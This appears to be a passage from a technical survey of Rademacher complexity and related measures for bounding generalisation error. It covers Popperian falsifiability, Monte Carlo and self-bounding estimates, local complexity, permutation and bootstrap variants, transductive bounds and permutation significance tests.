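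A good fit to the real labels is evidence of low true error to the extent that the class would probably have fit random labels poorly, and the bound shows how poor that fit must be. If the best rule in the class matches at least three quarters of random labels on average, the complexity is at least 0.5, and the bound guarantees nothing better than a coin toss, even for a rule that fits the real labels perfectly.

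Sterkenburg argues that the guarantees are relative to the class, and even its best rule may be poor. The guarantees therefore don't show that simple classes are more likely to contain the truth. He defends simplicity as a means to an end. On his account, someone who wants a stronger guarantee should express their assumptions as a simpler class, though their prior knowledge limits how far they can sensibly go. In a 2026 follow-up, he builds on this argument to justify regularisation, which means accepting a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity.

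Karl Popper, who argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, held that a theory earns credit by risking failure. *Falsification and future performance* (Balduzzi, 2011) applies this idea to learning by treating the class as a theory and each possible labelling of the sample as a claim about the world that the theory may or may not be able to fit. A theory is bold if, for most labellings, even its best rule gets a large share of the cases wrong, which is the same as having a low R̂(H). The theorem guarantees that a bold theory will predict well if it fits the real labels, but gives no such guarantee for a theory that can fit every labelling.

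*Information, learning and falsification* (2011) points out that counting the labellings a class can fit perfectly shows how many it rules out, but not how badly it fits those. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class fits random labels on average, takes both into account.

Balduzzi goes too far in presenting the theorem as a rigorous justification of Popper's intuition. Most of the labellings that a class "falsifies" in Balduzzi's sense never occurred, and ruling them out requires no test. Popper also denied that successful predictions make a theory more probable. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns a rule's accuracy and not its truth, but it does make past success a reason to expect future success. It can do so only because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

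Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, find that Popper's measure of falsifiability differs from the VC dimension. Popper's measure is the largest number d such that no d observations can refute the theory. For example, suppose the theory is that a straight line separates two kinds of points in a plane. Two points can never refute it, but three can, if they lie in a row with labels +1, −1, +1. Popper's dimension is therefore 2. The VC dimension is 3, because a line can separate three points under every possible labelling if they form a triangle. For flat boundaries in a space of n dimensions, the VC dimension rises to n + 1, while Popper's stays at 2. The measures differ because Popper's uses the least favourable arrangement of points and the VC dimension uses the most favourable one. Rademacher complexity avoids this choice by using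 the points in the sample.

Popper also tied falsifiability to the number of adjustable parameters, and he regarded sine curves as simple. By the standards of learning theory he was wrong about this, since the one-parameter sine class has infinite VC dimension. Corfield and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, in which Popper was interested in how scientists actively look for cases that would refute a theory, whereas a learner in statistical learning theory receives cases passively.

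Their example is the claim that a flat boundary separates men from women by weight, height and waist size. Suppose the data include a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A Popperian would search for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the three people lie on a straight line with the man in the middle. Under the theorem, she would count as one more mistake, and a harmless one if such women are rare. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) finds a closer match to Popper in a branch of learning theory where the learner chooses a case and asks for its label, though it calls even that match distant.

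Corfield and colleagues observe that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English edition of Popper's 1934 book, contains nothing about how far we can rely on the predictions of a well-tested theory. Yet people do rely on them, for instance when astronomers announce the next solar eclipse. Corfield and colleagues suggest that a guarantee of probable accuracy might have satisfied him, since it doesn't require calling any theory probably true. But such a guarantee covers only cases that arrive at random from the same source as the earlier data, not the awkward ones that Popper's scientist would look for.

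## How many random relabellings are needed, and can the estimate be made tighter?

A Monte Carlo estimate uses only N of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of random signs. If those N happen to be hard to fit, the estimate is too low, and so is the bound computed from it. More draws reduce this error, but the sample itself may still be unrepresentative, which the confidence term covers. The bound may also be loose even if every number in it is exact, as it is for thresholds with coin-toss labels.

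### How far off a single draw can be

With 200 draws, Hoeffding's inequality allows for an underestimate of up to 0.087 at 95% confidence, whatever the sample size. This is too pessimistic, because each draw uses n independent random labels, and each label has little effect on the result.

Changing one sign changes each rule's correlation with the signs by at most 2/n, so the best correlation also changes by at most 2/n. The average of the best correlation over N draws depends on nN signs, and changing one of them moves it by at most 2/(nN). By McDiarmid's inequality, the average falls short of the exact complexity by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nN)) with probability at most δ. With n = 100 cases, N = 200 draws and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.017.

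Only the product nN matters, so one draw on 10,000 cases is as reliable as 100 draws on 100 cases. The table gives the allowance for δ = 0.05 and the actual standard deviation of the estimate for one-sided thresholds, which follows from the random-walk argument.

| | 100 cases, 1 draw | 100 cases, 100 draws | 10,000 cases, 1 draw | 10,000 cases, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for any class | 0.245 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 | 0.00245 |
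| Standard deviation for thresholds | 0.067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 |
| Exact complexity of thresholds | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

On a large sample, a single random relabelling gives an estimate with a small absolute error, but the complexity of thresholds shrinks as fast as the error when the sample grows. The standard deviation of the estimate from one relabelling is more than 40% of the complexity at both sample sizes.

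### One draw for a guarantee, more for a comparison

For the guarantee, this spread matters less than it seems. *MCRapper* contains a theorem for a single draw that treats each case and its sign as one random input, so it needs McDiarmid's inequality only once. Replacing a case and its sign changes the worst gap by at most 1/n and the best correlation by at most 2/n. The worst gap minus the best correlation therefore moves by at most 3/n, and its average is at most 0. For ±1 rules, this gives:

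**With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies true error ≤ training error + best correlation in one draw + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).**

At δ = 0.05 and 100 cases, the last term is 0.37. It was 0.41 in the earlier theorem, which used the exact complexity, because that proof split δ between two inequalities. The argument also works if each case has N random signs instead of one, so the last term is the same for one draw, a hundred draws or all 2ⁿ. More draws only reduce the random variation in the middle term. The user has to keep whatever signs are drawn, because drawing ten sets and choosing the one with the lowest correlation would void the guarantee.

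Comparing two classes takes more draws. On 10,000 cases, a single draw can't reliably distinguish a complexity of 0.016 from one of 0.018 if its standard deviation is 0.0067. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of the average is 0.0007, and the difference will usually show. Using the same random labels for both classes also helps when labels that raise one estimate tend to raise the other.

Each draw requires a new search of H, so halving the Monte Carlo error takes four times as many searches. If search time is proportional to the number of cases, 100 searches on 100 cases take about as long as one search on 10,000 and leave the same Monte Carlo error. But the larger sample also makes the confidence term ten times smaller, and adding draws doesn't reduce that term at all. So when more data are available, it makes sense to use them before adding draws. When they aren't, a few dozen draws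 are usually plenty, and a computer can run them in parallel.

The experiments in *MCRapper* fit this advice. They concern pattern mining, such as finding groups of products that shoppers often buy together. Each pattern has a function that equals 1 for baskets containing all its products and 0 for other baskets, so the function's average is the pattern's frequency. The task is to bound the largest difference between a pattern's frequency in the sample and its true frequency. On 18 data sets, with samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 baskets, *MCRapper* compares bounds from 1, 10 and 100 draws with those from AMIRA, an older algorithm that replaces the simulation with a worst-case formula. The simulated bounds were always lower, and with 100 draws they were at least 34% lower. The timing tests used one draw, as a good compromise between tightness and speed. *Efficient Centrality Maximization with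 Rademacher Averages* (2023), which looks for the most important nodes in a network, also reports very accurate bounds from a small number of draws.

### When most flips change very little

McDiarmid's inequality assumes that every input could have the largest possible effect. This is reasonable for rules that output ±1, since every output has size 1. But it makes the bound much too loose for functions that are mostly 0. For example, a pattern that occurs in one basket in a thousand has the value 0 for all the others, and flipping the sign of a 0 changes nothing.

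*MCRapper* deals with this by using a bound on the functions' variance, instead of their range, in the step from the complexity to the largest error. Suppose a user wants all patterns with a true frequency of at least 5%. The patterns the algorithm might wrongly report are rarer than that, so their variance is at most 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, while a quantity that is always 0 or 1 can have a variance of up to 0.25. With ten draws on samples of 10,000 baskets, the method found at least as many patterns as a version based on AMIRA on every data set, and at least twice as many on 10 of the 18. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of simulating from that of using the variance.

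The Monte Carlo error in *MCRapper* still depends on the largest value any function can take. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (Pellegrina, 2021) removes most of this dependence. Let f be the function that best matches the current signs. Flipping the sign of case i lowers f's signed sum by at most 2|f(xᵢ)|, so the best sum in the class falls by at most that much. The drops from flipping each sign separately therefore add up to at most twice the sum of |f(xᵢ)| over all cases. A quantity is called *self-bounding* if its own value limits its total sensitivity to its inputs in roughly this way, and such quantities stay closer to their average than McDiarmid's inequality shows.

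In Pellegrina's bounds, the largest average absolute value of any function in the class, or the largest average square, mostly replaces the largest possible value. Pellegrina simulated the case of a million data points and δ = 0.05. With one draw, the standard allowance is 0.00245. If no function has an average absolute value above 0.001, the new formula gives about 0.00012. The standard formula would need about 400 draws to match that. Pellegrina and Vandin (2021) later proved a simpler bound in *SILVAN*, √(4w ln(1/δ)/(nN)), where w is the largest average square. It gives 0.00011 in the same setting.

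None of this helps with ±1 answers, because their average square is always 1. Applying the random signs to each rule's mistakes, scored 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, gives functions that are mostly 0 for accurate rules. But the formulas use the largest average square in the class, and a typical class also contains rules that are wrong half the time, so that value is still at least 1/2.

The same idea does help ordinary classifiers with the error from a finite sample. R̂(H) is itself self-bounding as the sample varies, so a small complexity on one sample is strong evidence that the average complexity is small. Pellegrina lists a bound that uses this property among the known results. For thresholds on 10,000 cases, it reduces the part of the confidence term that accounts for uncertainty about the average from 0.027 to 0.0056, and the total allowance from 0.057 to 0.035. On 100 cases, that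 part falls only from 0.27 to 0.24.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) presents a test that also estimates complexity from a sample. It checks whether the rules in a given class can be used to distinguish the data from a known reference source. If the class has low complexity on cases from the reference source but its estimated complexity on the actual data is too high, the data must come from somewhere else, and the test rejects them. If the estimate is low enough, the sample frequencies are accurate for all the rules at once, and the test can compare them with the reference frequencies.

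### Subtracting the average first

A class can have positive complexity even if no rule in it has a gap between its training error and its true error. One example is a class with two rules, one always right and the other always wrong. Their training errors, 0 and 1, equal their true errors, but the complexity of the class on 100 cases is 0.08, as it is for any rule and its opposite.

Cousins and Riondato (2020), in *Sharp uniform convergence bounds through empirical centralization*, solve this by subtracting each function's sample average before applying the signs. When the functions record mistakes, this turns both rules in the example into rows of zeros, so the complexity becomes 0. However, the calculation now requires the true labels, because a rule's average number of mistakes depends on them.

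Centring also makes the Monte Carlo error depend mainly on the variance instead of the average square. The two are almost equal for functions with values near 0, but can differ greatly otherwise. For example, a quantity that varies between 99 and 101 has an average square near 10,000 and a variance of at most 1. Without centring, the complexity can't fall below a level set by the average square, however little the functions vary.

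The sample average only approximates the true average. Correcting for this means dividing the complexity by a number slightly below 1, which raises it by 19% on 100 cases and 1.6% on 10,000.

Cousins and Riondato tested the method on classes of linear functions with 4, 64 and 256 inputs, using 32 draws and samples ranging from 4 cases to 10 million. Centring made the bounds worse on very small samples, but all the bounds were useless at that size. By about 200 cases, where the bounds start to become informative, centring was clearly better, and its advantage grew with the sample size. According to their poster on the same work, earlier bounds require a number of draws proportional to the squared range divided by the average square, which is around 1,000 for patterns that occur in one basket in a thousand. With the new bounds, a single draw is enough to get the best possible rate for large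 samples. They still recommend more draws for small samples, where the Monte Carlo error can be a significant part of the total.

### Measuring only the rules that could win

All the methods so far bound the gap for every rule in H, including very inaccurate ones. If the class contains an accurate rule, a rule with a true error of 0.5 has almost no chance of having the lowest training error on 10,000 cases, but it still raises the complexity. *Local Rademacher complexity* leaves such rules out and measures only the part of the class the learner might choose from.

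This helps more than you would expect from the smaller number of rules alone, because the training errors of accurate rules also vary less between samples. For a fixed rule with true error p, the standard deviation of the training error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 cases, this is 0.005 if p is 0.5, and 0.0003 if p is 0.001.

We need a bound on the errors to decide which rules to leave out, but such a bound is what we are trying to find. So we start with a loose bound and tighten it repeatedly.

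Suppose, for example, that we use thresholds to classify n = 10,000 cases, and a cut in the middle labels every case correctly. A threshold with an error of r then has its cut about rn cases from the middle, and it mislabels only the cases in between. By the random-walk argument, the complexity bound on the average worst gap among thresholds with an error of at most r is about 2.26√(r/n). For the whole class r is 0.5, which gives the earlier figure of 0.016.

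Empirical risk minimisation finds a threshold with no training errors here, so its true error is the same as its gap, and is at most about 0.016. We can therefore ignore all thresholds with larger errors. Putting r = 0.016 into the formula gives 0.0029, putting in 0.0029 gives 0.0012, and further rounds approach 0.0005. There the process stops, because putting in 0.0005 gives 0.0005 again. (A full proof adds confidence terms at each step, so the guaranteed figure is higher.)

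This stopping point is the *fixed point*. In general, let ψ(r) be a bound on the worst gap among rules whose error or variance is at most r. The bound must not fall as r grows, and it must not grow faster than √r. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) states the basic lemma that, unless such a function is zero everywhere, exactly one positive r* satisfies ψ(r*) = r*. The bound is smaller than r only when r is above r*, so we can keep tightening only above r*.

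For thresholds, r* is about 5.1/n. With 100 times as many cases, r* becomes 100 times smaller, while the complexity of the whole class becomes only 10 times smaller.

How much the rate improves depends on how noisy the labels are. With noisy labels, even the best rule makes mistakes, so theorists measure each rule by how much worse it is than the best one. If the labels are coin tosses, all thresholds are equally bad, so none can be left out and the rate stays at 1/√n. Most problems fall between noiseless labels and coin tosses. The rate is near 1/n if every rule that differs from the best one on many cases is also clearly worse.

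### Why the local version is hard to compute

Recent work mostly uses local complexity in proofs, without simulating random signs. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) studies a way of training generative models when the source of the data changes over time. It keeps only the functions whose average square is at most r, bounds their complexity with a formula, and solves for the fixed point. The error term is proportional to the number of parameters divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does much the same for a method of adjusting large neural networks with little compute.

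Computing the fixed point from data is harder, partly because its definition refers to the best rule in the class, which the learner doesn't know. Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, point out that the learner therefore can't calculate how much worse a given rule is than the best one, even on the available sample. The usual workaround uses training errors and the rule chosen by empirical risk minimisation, and adds terms to the bound to cover the difference.

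An ordinary training program can find the rule that best fits random labels, but now it also has to limit the search to rules with a low error on the *true* labels. If the program accepts weights, the user can work around this by choosing a number λ between 0 and 1, then giving each flipped label the weight 1 − λ and each unflipped label the weight 1 + λ. This favours rules that fit the true labels, and the result leads to an upper bound on the local complexity. But finding a good λ takes several searches, and the user has to repeat the process for different values of r.

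Pellegrina and Vandin chose a simpler approach for SILVAN, which estimates how many of the shortest paths in a network pass through each node. They sort the functions into groups with similar variance and compute a separate bound for each group, a technique called *peeling*. Theorists had long used peeling, but the proofs need very large constants when the same data determine both the groups and the bounds. SILVAN avoids this by using a small separate sample to form the groups. It gives tight bounds for the low-variance functions without finding a fixed point.

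Bartl and Mendelson question whether local Rademacher complexity is the right quantity. They study numerical predictions with squared error, where extreme values in the data can make the signed sums very large. They show that if the learner knows roughly how far apart the functions in the class are, it can use a procedure whose error depends only on those distances and the noise level, as it would if the data followed a bell curve. However, the result requires the class to contain every weighted average of its functions, so it doesn't apply to classes of ±1 rules.

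Another recent method gets local information from an ordinary training program. Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, describes a procedure for numerical predictions that needs one set of random signs and one extra fit:

1. Fit the data, and subtract each prediction from the observed value to get a residual.
2. Give each residual a random sign, multiply it by a chosen scale, and add it to the prediction.
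3. Fit the same method to these artificial values.
4. Measure how closely the changes in the predictions follow the signed residuals.

A method that follows the artificial noise closely probably also followed the real noise. The artificial values are centred on the existing predictions, so the procedure measures flexibility near the chosen fit without the user having to define a neighbourhood or search inside it.

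Wainwright tested this on curves ranging from a step function to a smooth one, using one fitting method suited to steps and another suited to smooth curves. As the curves changed, one method got better and the other got worse. The estimated errors followed the true errors, so they could be used to choose between the methods. The guarantee covers only certain methods that minimise squared error, although the procedure can be used with others. The right scale for the noise also depends on an unknown error that has to be bounded separately. The guarantee applies to new measurements of the same cases, not to new cases.

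Two follow-ups relax these limits. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025) uses two extra fits and replaces the residuals with derivatives of the loss function, again without needing to know the function class. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) extends the guarantee to new cases drawn at random from the source.

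## What changes when labels are shuffled instead of flipped?

Tossing a coin for each label produces labels that carry no information about the cases. So does shuffling the real labels, as Wang and colleagues did with their tumours. With either method, we then measure how well the best rule in H fits the new labels. But the two methods can give very different results when one label is much more common than the other.

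### Four ways to draw the labels

*Permutation Complexity Bound on Out-Sample Error* (Magdon-Ismail, 2010) compares measures that differ only in where the artificial labels come from. *Permutation complexity* uses the real labels in a random order. *Bootstrap complexity* uses labels drawn at random from the real ones with replacement, so the number of +1 labels can change. The labels can also be random signs, either independent coin tosses or a random sequence with equal numbers of +1 and −1.

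The rest of the procedure stays the same. We find the rule with the lowest training error e on the artificial labels, compute 1 − 2e, and average over many draws. The table gives the exact averages for two small classes.

| Artificial labels | Two-sided thresholds, 4 cases | Two constant rules, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair signs (Rademacher) | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Balanced signs | 0.67 | 0 |
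| Draws from the real labels (bootstrap) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Shuffle of the real labels (permutation) | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A two-sided threshold cuts a line at one point and may give either label to either side. On four cases, these rules can produce the eight labellings that change sign at most once from left to right, and they score 1 on those. On each of the other eight, the best threshold makes one mistake and scores 0.5, so the average for fair signs is 0.75. Only six of the sixteen sequences are balanced, and thresholds fit two of them perfectly, ++−− and −−++. The average for balanced signs is therefore (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.67.

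Because two of the four real labels in this example are +1 and two are −1, drawing from them with replacement is the same as tossing fair coins, and shuffling them is the same as drawing balanced signs. In the example with the constant rules, 90 of the 100 real labels are +1, so the methods that use the real labels give much higher values.

Bootstrap and permutation complexity are close on large samples, whatever the labels. Magdon-Ismail proves that they differ by at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 cases and 0.01 for 10,000. The bound holds because we can turn a shuffle into a bootstrap draw by flipping just enough labels to match the draw's number of +1s. This takes at most √n/2 flips on average, and each flip changes the best correlation by at most 2/n.

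### Splitting the sample in half

Balanced signs are closely related to the *maximal discrepancy*, an estimate that needs only one search of H. Bartlett and colleagues split the sample into two equal halves and look for the rule whose error on the first half exceeds its error on the second by the most. The maximal discrepancy is this largest difference. If it is large, some rule in H performs very differently on two samples from the same source, so its training error could also be far from its true error.

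To compute it, flip every label in the first half, leave the second half alone, and find the rule with the lowest training error on the result. Suppose a rule has error a on the first half and b on the second. Flipping the labels turns its mistakes on the first half into correct answers and its correct answers into mistakes, so its new training error is

e = ((1 − a) + b)/2.

Rearranging gives a − b = 1 − 2e, so the rule with the lowest error on the altered labels also has the largest discrepancy. For example, if the lowest error is 0.3, the largest discrepancy is 0.4.

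The proof that maximal discrepancy bounds the generalisation gap doesn't need random signs. As before, we start from the largest difference between a rule's error on a ghost sample and its training error. We then split both samples in half and choose the rule with the largest difference for each half separately, which can't lower the total. Each half compares n/2 ghost cases with n/2 real ones. Since all the cases come from the same source, this is equivalent to comparing the two halves of a single sample, so the average worst gap is at most the average maximal discrepancy.

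McDiarmid's inequality then gives the same confidence term as for a single draw of fair signs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error is at most the sum of its training error, the maximal discrepancy, and 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Bartlett and Mendelson give a bound of this form.

The result depends on how the sample is split, so we may prefer to average over many random splits. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this average still depends on the real labels, because flipping exactly half of them preserves some information about the original pattern. For thresholds on four cases, the average is 0.67 if a threshold can fit the real labels perfectly and 0.83 if none can. Averaged over all sixteen possible sets of real labels, the value is 0.75, the same as for fair signs.

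This makes the terms easy to confuse. Magdon-Ismail equates the average over splits with permutation complexity when the real labels are balanced, but the two can still differ under the paper's formula, which includes the real labels. If those labels are +−+−, the two values are 0.83 and 0.67. Bartlett and colleagues use the name "expected maximal discrepancy" for a formula with independent signs, which equals R̂(H) for 0–1 loss.

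### Weights of other sizes

Bartlett and Mendelson also define a *Gaussian complexity*, which multiplies each answer by a random number from a bell curve instead of a random label. The number's sign acts as the artificial label, and its size determines how much the case counts. Gaussian complexity is at least a constant times Rademacher complexity, and at most another constant times ln n times Rademacher complexity.

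Fromont (2006), in *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification*, allows any independent random weights that are symmetric around zero and have a finite average size. The weights multiply a rule's mistakes, and dividing the results by the weights' average size puts them on a common scale.

Fromont also obtains a penalty from the bootstrap, which draws n cases from the sample with replacement and keeps their labels. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. A rule does much better on the new sample than on the original if it gets the repeated cases right and the missing ones wrong. The penalty is the largest such difference in H, averaged over many resamples and multiplied by about 2.7. Finding the rule with the largest difference amounts to flipping the labels of the missing cases and giving the repeated ones extra weight, so this method also creates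 artificial labels.

Random signs fit the same scheme. If each case appears either twice or not at all, with equal probability, then one minus the number of appearances is a fair ±1 sign. The formula then multiplies the signed average of the mistakes by 2, which gives R̂(H). Fromont considers this factor too pessimistic and reports that about 1 seemed right in experiments. This is also the correct factor when the real labels are coin tosses.

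### A bound for shuffled labels

For classes that contain the opposite of each of their rules, Magdon-Ismail proves the following:

**With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies true error ≤ training error + permutation complexity + 13√(ln(6/δ)/(2n)).**

Golland and colleagues asked in 2005 whether permutation statistics are directly linked to the generalisation gap, and the theorem answers their question. But its last term is large. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, it is 0.20, compared with 0.041 in the theorem for fair signs. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 40,000 cases, compared with 1,660 for fair signs.

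Shuffled labels are harder to analyse than fair signs for two reasons. They depend on one another, because a label assigned to one case is no longer available for the others. They also come from the data, whereas the proof for fair signs uses coin flips to choose which real cases to swap with their ghost twins, which works because the flips are independent of both samples.

We can also describe a shuffle by signs, with +1 for each case whose label stays the same and −1 for each case whose label changes. But the real labels determine which sequences of signs are possible. For instance, if every label is +1, no shuffle changes any label, so the only possible sequence is all +1s. Using these signs to decide the swaps would therefore make the swaps depend on the sample.

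Magdon-Ismail's solution is to add a second ghost sample, independent of both the real sample and the first ghost sample. The proof works as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels of the second ghost sample and note which of them change.
2. Use this pattern to decide which real cases to swap with their twins in the first ghost sample.
3. Replace the pattern with the one that the same shuffle would produce from the real labels, and show that this makes little difference.
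4. Do the same for the labels of the first ghost sample.

In step 3, we sort each sample so that the cases labelled +1 come first. If 900 of 1,000 labels are +1 in the real sample and 910 are +1 in the second ghost sample, the sorted lists disagree in ten places, so the patterns from the same shuffle disagree in at most 20. Because both samples come from the same source, the difference between the two counts typically grows only like √n, and its effect on the average correlation shrinks like 1/√n. After the replacement, the real cases are paired with a shuffle of their own labels, as permutation complexity requires.

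The cases in a sorted list are no longer independent draws from the source, so the sorting needs more justification than the paper gives. Swapping twins with the same label is still harmless, since either could equally well have been in either sample. Twins with different labels are a problem, but sorting leaves few of them, and their effect also shrinks like 1/√n.

The factor of 13 is the sum of four parts. Allowing for the worst gap to exceed its average adds 1. Replacing the patterns adds 4 for the real sample and 4 for the first ghost sample. The last 4 comes from using the permutation complexity of the observed sample instead of its average over all samples.

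A second theorem shows that one random shuffle is enough if we accept a larger confidence term. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply directly to shuffles, so the proof applies it to bootstrap draws, which are independent, and then uses how close the bootstrap complexity is to the shuffle complexity. Magdon-Ismail still recommends averaging over a few shuffles in practice.

### When one label is much more common

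The two constant rules, "always +1" and "always −1", show the main weakness of permutation complexity. If 90 of 100 labels are +1, 90 are still +1 after any shuffle, so "always +1" gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the permutation complexity is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. If fair coin flips set the labels instead, the complexity is only about 0.08.

The high value does not come from overfitting. If the source produces +1 90% of the time, the worst gap between true error and training error for these two rules averages only about 0.024. More data would reduce this gap, but the permutation complexity would stay near 0.80. For "always +1", which has a true error of 0.10, the theorem's bound is at least 0.90 before adding the confidence term.

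An obvious remedy is to subtract the average label ȳ from each label before shuffling. Here ȳ is 0.8, so each +1 becomes 0.2 and each −1 becomes −1.8. These values add up to zero, and both constant rules now score 0. Magdon-Ismail conjectures that this *centred* version gives a better bound for every rule at once. (The experiments on choosing between models that accompany the theorem also use an estimate with the bias removed.)

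No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since. It also can't hold if we just replace the original complexity with the centred one. A class that can fit any labels has a centred complexity of 1 − ȳ², or 0.36 in the example. But such a class may contain a rule that is right on every case in the sample and wrong on all others, which gives a gap of 1. To cover this rule, we would have to multiply the centred complexity by at least 1/(1 − ȳ²). This factor is 2.8 for a 90/10 split of the labels and 25 for a 99/1 split, so no single constant works for all data.

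### Predicting a fixed set of cases

So far the aim has been to predict labels for new cases from an unknown source, but sometimes all the cases are available from the start. For example, an archive may have a fixed collection of photographs, with labels for only some of them. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (El-Yaniv and Pechyony, 2009) studies this problem, called *transductive learning*. The population consists of m + u cases with fixed labels. The learner sees all the cases but only the labels of m of them, chosen at random, and must predict the other u labels. The test error is the share of those u labels that a rule gets wrong.

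This setting requires no assumption about where the cases came from, since the only randomness is in which labels the learner sees. The learner may also choose H after looking at all the unlabelled cases, which would invalidate the usual bounds. But the training and test cases are no longer independent, because a case in one set can't be in the other.

El-Yaniv and Pechyony therefore use a second random division of the same population as their ghost sample. A case that is in the training set in one division and the test set in the other gets a plus or minus sign, depending on the order. Cases that stay in the same set cancel out. Their *transductive Rademacher complexity* models this by randomly giving each case +1, −1 or 0, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the training and test sets are the same size.

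The independent signs only approximate the two random divisions, and correcting for this adds a term of about 10/√m for sets of equal size. With 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, the correction is 0.10, and the confidence term at δ = 0.05 adds another 0.017.

Tolstikhin, Zhivotovskiy and Blanchard (2015), in *Permutational Rademacher Complexity*, avoid the correction by not using independent signs. They split the *training set* into two parts at random, find the rule with the largest difference in error between the parts, and average over all such splits. If the parts are equal, this is the maximal discrepancy averaged over splits. They prove that, for training and test sets of equal, even size,

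½ × average complexity ≤ average worst (test error − training error) ≤ average complexity.

Neither the upper nor the lower bound for shuffled labels has an extra term. Koltchinskii's lower bound for fair random signs subtracts 1/(2√n), which makes it useless for thresholds. The upper bound for shuffled labels also holds when the two parts differ in size.

The proof of the upper limit uses the fact that a rule's error on the test set or the training set equals its average error over random subsets of that set. So we can replace the full sets with random subsets, one from each, and choose the best rule after drawing them, which can only increase the difference. If the two subsets together have m cases, they are distributed exactly like a random training set split into two parts.

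To get a guarantee, the learner adds the complexity of the actual training set and a confidence term to the training error. With 10,000 cases in each set and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.038, while the extra terms in El-Yaniv and Pechyony's bound total 0.118.

Tolstikhin and colleagues also show how much the complexity can differ between balanced and fair signs. For ±1 rules on 100 cases, replacing fair signs with balanced ones can raise the complexity by at most 8.7%, and can change it by at most 0.1 in either direction. For example, the complexity falls from 0.08 to 0 for the constant rules and rises from 0.92 to 1 for the class of all labellings with exactly 50 +1s. With 10,000 cases, the largest possible increase is 0.8%.

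These inequalities also lead to a weak version of the bound that Magdon-Ismail conjectured. Dealing out shuffled labels splits the cases into two groups, those that get +1 and those that get −1. The centred complexity is (1 − ȳ²)/2 times the average, over such splits, of the largest difference between a rule's mean answers in the two groups. If we hold the number of +1 labels fixed and average over samples, it follows that

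average R̂(H) ≤ 2/(1 − ȳ²) × average centred complexity + 1/√n.

The right-hand side also bounds the average worst gap, since that gap is at most the average of R̂(H). But for a 90/10 split of the labels, the factor in front of the centred complexity is 5.6. A learner who wants a guarantee does better to generate the random labels with fair coin tosses, because R̂(H) bounds the gap without this factor, however unbalanced the original labels are.

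## How does a permutation significance test differ from a complexity estimate?

Statisticians shuffled labels to test whether the labels were related to the cases long before anyone shuffled them to measure complexity. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces this *permutation test* to Ronald Fisher in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman developed it further a few years later. Fisher assumed that the user would work through every possible order of the labels. In 1957, Meyer Dwass examined the version commonly used today, which takes a random selection of orders.

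The test has four steps:

1. State the *null hypothesis*, here that the labels are unrelated to the cases.
2. Choose a *statistic*, a number that tends to be larger when labels and cases are related, and compute it for the real labels. The best correlation that any rule in H reaches is one option.
3. Shuffle the labels B times and recompute the statistic each time.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the *p-value* is p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

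For example, if 3 of 99 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, p is 0.04. Researchers often call a result significant if p is at most 0.05. When Wang and colleagues tried a gene-selection method on prostate tumours, it fit all 50 shuffles perfectly, so its perfect fit to the real labels has a p-value of 51/51, or 1.

The added 1 counts the real order of the labels, which is one of the possible orders and always does as well as itself. Leaving it out produces too many false positives. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, there are no ties, and B is 20. Then b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20. Phipson and Smyth show that b/B is at most 0.05 for two of these 21 values, so the false-positive rate is 9.5%. With the added 1, only b = 0 counts as significant, and the rate is 4.8%.

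More shuffles shrink this error, but it can still matter with many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get b = 0 even if no gene were related to the labels. Without the added 1, their p-values would be exactly zero and would stay zero after any correction for the number of genes.

### Why the p-value is valid

A p-value is *valid* if, under the null hypothesis, the chance that p ≤ α is at most α. A permutation test's p-value is valid if the data are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. As *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) notes, independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, five +1s and five −1s in random order are exchangeable but not independent, because the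 first nine determine the tenth.

If the labels are exchangeable given the cases, the real order is one more random shuffle. The real statistic and the B shuffled ones are then exchangeable too, so the real one is equally likely to be any of the B + 1 values. The p-value is at most α only if no more than α(B + 1) of the values, including the real one, are at least as large as the real one. At most α(B + 1) values can meet this condition, and ties only reduce the number, so the chance that the real statistic is among them is at most α. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) uses this argument for a test that combines many statistics.

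The proof doesn't depend on what the statistic is or how accurately a program computes it. A program that often misses the best rule in H underestimates complexity, but it still gives a valid p-value if it treats real and shuffled labels alike. The test may miss more real relationships, though.

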